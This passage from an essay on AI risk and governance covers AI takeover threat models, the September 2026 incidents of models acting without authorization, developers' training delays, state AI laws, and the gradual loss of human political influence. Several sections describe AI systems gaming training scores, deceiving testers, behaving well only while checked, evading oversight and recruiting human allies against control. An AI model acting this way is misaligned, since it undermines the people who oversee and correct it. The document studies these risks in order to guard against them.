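Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the quantities in his model. Their central estimates imply little diversion "for now", but they are weak evidence because they are opinions from the kind of system he is studying. The more basic limit is that price discipline works only on an agent whose objectives include the firm's profit, so it does not restrain an agent whose only objective is its score.

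### Power requires more than intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't depend on AI having good motives. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. An AI system likewise needs bank accounts, passwords, machines and legal authority to have power, and somebody has to grant it access to them.

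They expect organizations to grant such access gradually. A firm that has seen an agent mishandle small purchases will not let it run the whole budget. People can also limit a system without outthinking it. A bank can cap payments, require two approvals, keep records the agent cannot alter, and cut the connection automatically when something unusual happens. Bank tellers work under similar rules, which do not require managers to be cleverer than the tellers. This supervision would also give people work as AI takes over other tasks.

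The September incidents partly support this view. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments from the internet, as intended, would have prevented them, so an ordinary access limit would have been enough. But the limit failed because of an ordinary human mistake, which gave the models access to real companies that nobody had decided to grant. The argument shows that institutions can restrict AI's power, but not that they will do so carefully everywhere.

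When people extend an agent's authority gradually, its good record with small purchases is a useful guide only if it behaves the same way with large ones. An agent that behaves well because someone is checking may behave differently once it has enough authority to avoid the checks.

Christiano also thinks AI could get around institutions by using the people in them. He said, in the lecture that Gibbs reports, that a system working against human control could recruit allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Institutions are better at limiting a system that acts alone than one with human supporters.

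### Christiano's warning and the reply

Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" as people do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026).

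He reasons that training rewards high scores rather than real helpfulness, that models are learning to game the scoring, and that people will find it increasingly hard to judge systems more capable than themselves. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton compared that situation to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

The best reply is that the incidents themselves differed from a takeover. A takeover would require AI systems to pursue their own goals for a long time, probably together, while people and other AI systems tried to stop them. In the four cases that Anthropic assessed in September, single models pursued the tasks they had been given, with their usual safeguards off. The investigators found no wider goals or coordination. Most of the monitors now in place would have caught this behavior.

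In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that the risk depends on how carefully developers train models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold back a model when something seems wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but regards even the best current practice as woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

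The reply is good evidence about present systems but much weaker evidence about the ones Christiano has in mind. The deception in the UK test also makes the reply less reassuring than the September assessment alone would suggest. Christiano's 10% is a judgment that nobody can check against past cases, and a year without a takeover would hardly test it. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 10% and 1% were equally likely to be correct would still give the higher figure a 48% chance after such a year.

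### What companies can do alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would probably let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His November essay proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a government role in pacing the most advanced models. Under that limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

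Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

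Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both can be right, because the delay is expensive for one company and gives its researchers useful time, but its rivals can keep training. OpenAI has also slowed or paused some training and releases, though neither it nor Anthropic is stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

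A company can also abandon a promise that only it enforces. Karpf welcomes Amodei's point that competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself and observes that the company calling for a slower race is the one in front. These objections are a reason to have someone else set the pace of AI development, but they don't show that the current pace is safe.

### What governments can enforce

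Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines will make it easy to see which companies have complied, but an auditor whom a company hires under a voluntary agreement can't force that company to do anything.

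State laws are binding. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe their main requirements.

| Measure | What it can enforce | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own delay | Its own schedule, until it changes its mind | Slow its rivals |
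| White House Accord | Nothing in court, though missing a public deadline is embarrassing | Penalize a company that drops out |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Ensure that a published plan is good enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Deter a large company through the fine alone |
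| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Require an audit of the models of 2026 and 2027 |
| Liability law | Compensation after the harm | Recover more than the company owns |

The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for the smallest of them, a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue. The reporting rules may matter more than the fines. For incidents serious enough to be covered, they would shorten delays like the one between the false tip in July and its disclosure in October. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic overlooked the Opus 4.6 incident for seven months.

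All three state laws mainly require companies to disclose and document what they do. Amodei's proposal would go further and let the government block risky training. He wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, but Congress has not passed any such law. Officials would also need the skills to judge when to block training. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models.

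The June order against Anthropic shows that the government can already act much faster than any of these laws, though not necessarily with good judgment. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes a dispute in which personality clashes and poor communication played a large part, and the customers who lost access had no say in it. Such an order also works only on a model that runs on the company's own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, no government can recall every copy, and American rules do not bind developers in China.

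For that reason, Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. As a first step, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Either government can use it to warn the other that a system is out of control, but the hotline does not oblige either of them to shut a system down.

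## Political power when human labor is no longer needed

A government that can shut down a dangerous AI system protects ordinary people only if it has reasons to listen to them. Elections are one reason, and another is that governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. AI could remove the second even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

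### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their societies without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
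2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition rewards firms and governments that replace people, so those that refuse lose ground.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and strikes, boycotts and votes lose force.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so anyone who gains influence in one can use it in the others.
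6. If people lose enough influence in all three, they may be unable to win it back, or even to secure what they need to live.

Every step can happen simply because each firm or ministry does what works best for it at the time, even if no AI disobeys and no one plots to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence in the first step is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers receive about 60% of national income, so people are on both sides of most transactions. A café serves the coffee its customers like because they can pay for it, and most of them can pay because they work.

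In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. This would be hard to notice, since growth would be high and shops would be full. In the severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

The second step requires AI that is close to AGI in the wide sense, because a state that needs human soldiers and nurses still depends on people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. The last step is also demanding because, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose every realistic way to restore their influence, and depending on AI does not necessarily cause that. For instance, a city depends completely on its water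 company but still regulates it.

### A port without dockworkers

Suppose a port employs 10,000 dockworkers, who earn $1 billion a year and pay 30% of it in tax. A strike costs the owner $50 million a day, so the owner and the government both listen to the union. Then the owner automates the port with machines that cost almost nothing to run. Profits rise by $1 billion a year, which the government also taxes at 30%. The treasury still receives $300 million a year, but from one company instead of 10,000 households, and nobody can stop the port by striking.

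The change also affects culture. The dockworkers used to read a union newspaper and argue about it in the union hall, but the newspaper and the hall both closed when members stopped paying dues. Former dockworkers now discuss politics mostly with AI companions, which their developer has tuned to keep people talking. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas used to need people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can produce, test and spread ideas much faster, whether or not those ideas benefit their audience.

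Next, the owner asks for a law against protests near the port. Ministers pass it because they need the company's $300 million and have less to fear from people who can no longer strike. Drones enforce the law, so no police officer can refuse to arrest a cousin. The owner then automates the railway too and meets less resistance than before.

The dockworkers still have 10,000 votes. If enough other voters agreed with them, they could remove the government and get the law repealed. The argument holds only if votes also become less effective. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen if AI shapes what voters believe and drafts laws too complicated for legislators to follow.

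Redistribution would solve part of the problem but could make another part worse. A state pension would replace the dockworkers' wages, but it would make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would lose their income as well as their political influence if the state failed.

### AI revenue and oil revenue

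In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AGI to oil. Both take a lot of capital to develop and can bring their owners income with little help from the population. Many countries rich in oil or minerals have slow growth and widespread poverty, which economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that governments funded by oil have little financial reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies funded by AI to have the same incentives, and call this the intelligence curse.

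Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a girl's education, and as a result she pays $400,000 more in tax over her career. If AI does her job instead, the government spends the same $150,000 and gets no extra tax back. Drago and Laine use this reasoning against the hope that people will keep jobs because customers prefer humans. Parents may want a human teacher, but the teacher's job still depends on someone funding the school.

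They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies ever provided shares as large as oil does in those two countries, governments would have much less financial reason to care whether people could find work.

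AI could weaken a government's dependence on people more than oil does. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, but AI could replace the officials. Rulers of an oil state also have some reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, a reason they would not have with AI, which does not run out.

However, governments spend money on people for reasons other than raising revenue. Every rich democracy pays pensions to people who will never repay them in tax. The intelligence curse would remove one motive for looking after people, so its effect depends on how strong the other motives are.

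### Oil states with different results

Oil states differ widely in how well their citizens live and how democratic they are. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and Norwegians are among the richest and happiest people in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies did not.

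Autocracies also differ in how much resource wealth they share with their citizens. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services and cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to use Oman as an example of a country where most citizens live in abject poverty.

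Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt share more of the money. This makes Oman a less reassuring example for AI, because rulers who share money out of fear can stop once the threat is gone. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolts much easier to prevent.

Norway is an encouraging example, but it only partly tests what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' labor. About 70% of its government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs, so the state still needs them. The Gulf monarchies, with their oil-funded public jobs, are closer to a world without useful human labor. Their citizens have done well materially but have little power to replace their rulers. This suggests that a population can keep a good income for decades without controlling its government.

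The evidence from oil therefore suggests that democracies that are strong before the money arrives have a good chance of staying democratic, while the outcome in countries without strong democratic institutions depends on what their rulers want or fear.

### Why states shared power in the first place

If governments extended rights because they needed people, the loss of that need is more worrying. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their populations because they relied on them for taxes and soldiers. The political scientist Margaret Levi stressed that governments collect taxes mostly through voluntary compliance, because forcing everyone to pay would be too expensive. Kulveit and colleagues also think South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic governments had spent two generations educating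 a workforce.

Usefulness alone has never guaranteed people rights; serfs were useful but lacked them. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on schooling, argues that public schools arose partly because governments that had faced violent unrest feared their people and invested in schooling to make them more obedient.

People have had power because together they could penalize their rulers by striking, refusing to pay, rebelling or voting. Labor is one important source of this ability. If AI removed that source, people would have to rely on the others, and AI could weaken several of those at the same time.

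### Seizing power with AI that obeys

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, but a small group could also use obedient AI to take power deliberately. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho also accepts that AI might create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

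Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to close parliament. Today, thousands of soldiers have to carry out the order, and the plan may fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems run the army and obey only the president, they can carry out the order without anyone else's cooperation. This danger grows as the systems get better at following the president's intentions.

The two dangers need different remedies. To prevent a coup, a country could forbid any single office from commanding AI-run forces, build systems that refuse plainly illegal orders, and give courts access to records of every command. None of that would help the dockworkers, who lost their influence through lawful decisions. Giving every citizen shares in the port would help them but would not stop the president. However, gradual disempowerment makes a coup easier, because a population that can no longer strike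 has fewer ways to resist.

### Rights that do not depend on usefulness

Pensioners keep their votes and property even though few employers need them. In October 2026, about two-fifths of American adults had no job, and their votes counted as much as those of people with jobs. People therefore don't automatically lose their rights when they stop being economically useful, which leaves a gap between the second and fourth steps of the argument.

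But pensioners have powerful allies in workers, who are their children and expect to become pensioners themselves. A party that took away pensioners' vote would alarm almost everyone. If everyone lived like pensioners, nobody would have the economic leverage to defend the rest. Rights can also remain in law but lose their effect. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country that still holds elections, but where politicians depend on AI to tell them what the law is, what to change and how to write it.

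The example of pensioners is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their rights soon after losing their jobs. It is much less reassuring over several generations, as fewer people remember why rulers once had to bargain with workers.

### Ownership as a source of power

People who lose their leverage as workers could gain leverage as owners, through their own shares or a public fund. A dockworker who owned a share of the port would profit from automation and have a say in it.

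However, keeping a share of the economy is harder than keeping an income. Suppose citizens own half of all capital, and capital earns 20% a year. They live on half of their return and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. The other owners reinvest their entire return, so their wealth grows by 20%.

| Years from now | Citizens' wealth compared with today | Citizens' share of all capital |
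|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 30% |
| 20 | 6.7 times | 15% |
| 30 | 17 times | 7% |

After 30 years the citizens are 17 times richer but have lost most of their votes as shareholders. This is the milder form of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Citizens could slow it by saving more. If they spent only a tenth of their return, they would still own about 42% after 20 years, and in a very rich economy that might be plenty to live on.

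Kulveit and colleagues also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also protects its owners only while courts enforce their rights. A government that needed nobody's cooperation could confiscate citizens' shares, so citizens who own shares would still depend on the courts and have a reason to defend them.

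### AI advocates for ordinary people

AI could make citizens less useful, but it could also give them more power. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could have an AI read her lease, find the clause her landlord has broken and prepare the case. An AI adviser could read a 900-page bill and tell a voter which three pages affect her. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep pace with other AI systems.

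But landlords and ministries will have AI too, and probably more of it. If the tenant's adviser can examine ten legal strategies and the landlord's can examine ten thousand, the tenant may be better informed than she is today and still lose more often. Her adviser also runs on the computers of a company that may have its own interests in housing law.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes how AI advisers could weaken people well before AI replaces them. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. These teams still include people, so the change would not appear in employment figures.

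AI advocates help people most when someone already has a duty to respond. A judge must consider a tenant's argument no matter who wrote it, but a company that no longer needs its dockworkers can ignore their petition even if an AI has written it well.

### Keeping AI in many hands

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes "defensive acceleration". He wants developers to speed up work on technologies, such as secure software, that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. If many people and organizations have capable AI and good defenses, it is harder for a would-be dictator to seize power.

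Drago and Laine similarly propose averting AI catastrophes, spreading AI that makes people more economically useful, and democratizing institutions. They doubt that better institutions would last on their own, because the financial incentive to neglect people would remain. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) is more skeptical of spreading AI in general and prefers requiring developers to let outside companies adapt their models to the interests of different users, without publishing the models for anyone to copy.

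Dispersal is a better defense against a coup than against gradual disempowerment. A thousand small automated ports need no more dockworkers than one large one, and each owner still has to cut costs to survive. Large companies also have an advantage where training AI is expensive and extra copies are cheap. A dangerous model is hard to recall once many people have copies. Greenblatt's rule would reduce that last problem, but it requires a regulator strong enough to make the largest developers comply.

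### The 2026 midterms

Voters could avoid much of this danger by acting before they lose their leverage. The November 2026 US midterms gave some evidence of whether they will. Democrats won large majorities in Congress, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI as an issue decided few votes outside some local contests.

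The polls seem to conflict mainly because their questions differed. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal. But in an NBC exit poll reported in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found a similar result for data centers alone. In the *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. AI therefore seems to have been one concern among several for many voters and the main concern for very few. But its importance to voters may be rising. Fortune reported in June that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research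 survey but had gained more importance than any other.

The local ballots are better evidence because voters decided directly. The side against development won 40 of 41 contests over data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

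These votes also show that voters can have leverage that does not come from their labor, since data centers need land, electricity and permits. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity. However, companies can look for other sites, and Elon Musk said data centers in space were looking "pretty appealing".

Eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers, according to a September poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

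Industry money did not obviously prevail in the election. Gage reports that AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the side that wants lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups focused on safety or critical of the industry. Because the side that wants lighter regulation was outspent, the election was a weak test of whether companies can buy policy.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, but the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan wants Congress to act soon, and argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028. By then, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), voters will be judging whether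 politicians managed to do anything.

Even a strong law on dangerous models might not slow gradual disempowerment. Voters can see a data center and object to it, but they are unlikely to notice when a ministry lets AI write its regulations. If they do notice, the regulations may look better than the old ones. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that voters were less angry about any particular use of AI than about feeling that the world was "less and less in their control". He admitted he knew of no robust policy response to their fears about work.

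The midterms took place while the economy still depended heavily on human labor, so they can't show how much influence voters would have if it didn't. They do show that voters can still obstruct a very rich industry, and that there is still some time left to act early.

### Measuring how much institutions need people

Nobody yet measures this dependence systematically, but existing figures suggest it is still high. The US labor share has been stable for over a century, and even in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, it falls only to 45% by 2030. However, the labor share is a poor measure of who makes the decisions.

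Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely read or watched material comes mainly from AI. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

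Most of these indicators would measure how much influence people have now, but not whether they could regain it. A government could test that by running part of its tax office without AI for a week each year. If the staff could no longer do the work, officials would know that they had lost one way to regain influence, even if the AI had never made a serious mistake.

### Institutions to fix in advance

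Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs firms and countries, the more they gain by evading it. But their argument and the replies to it point to some institutions that people would need to strengthen while their governments still depend on them.

| Institution | What could be lost by waiting | What to settle early |
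|---|---|---|
| Army and police | Soldiers and officers who can refuse an order | Several independent offices must approve the use of AI-run forces, and courts can read their orders |
| Courts and elections | Judges and voters who understand the laws | People make final rulings, and legislators can explain any law they pass |
| Public finances | Workers' power to withhold labor and taxes | Citizens have a legal claim on AI income that one parliament cannot easily cancel |
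| Company ownership | A large enough stake to outvote other owners | Citizens' shares carry votes, and part of the return goes into buying more |
| AI advisers | Advice from someone who has no stake in the outcome | Everyone can use an adviser that neither the government nor its developer can secretly steer |
| Data center permits | Local power over land and electricity | Public authorities can refuse or withdraw permission, and essential services keep a backup |
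| International agreements | The ability to keep people in important roles without falling behind rivals | Countries accept the same limits on replacing people in armies and governments |

Armies and courts should come first, because every other protection depends on someone enforcing it. A citizen's claim on AI income is worth little if the government can ignore the judge who upholds it. International limits may be the hardest to agree on, since a country that automates its army gains an advantage over one that waits. Norway built its courts and civil service decades before it found oil. Countries that expect AGI within ten or twenty years have much less time, and many would start with weaker institutions.
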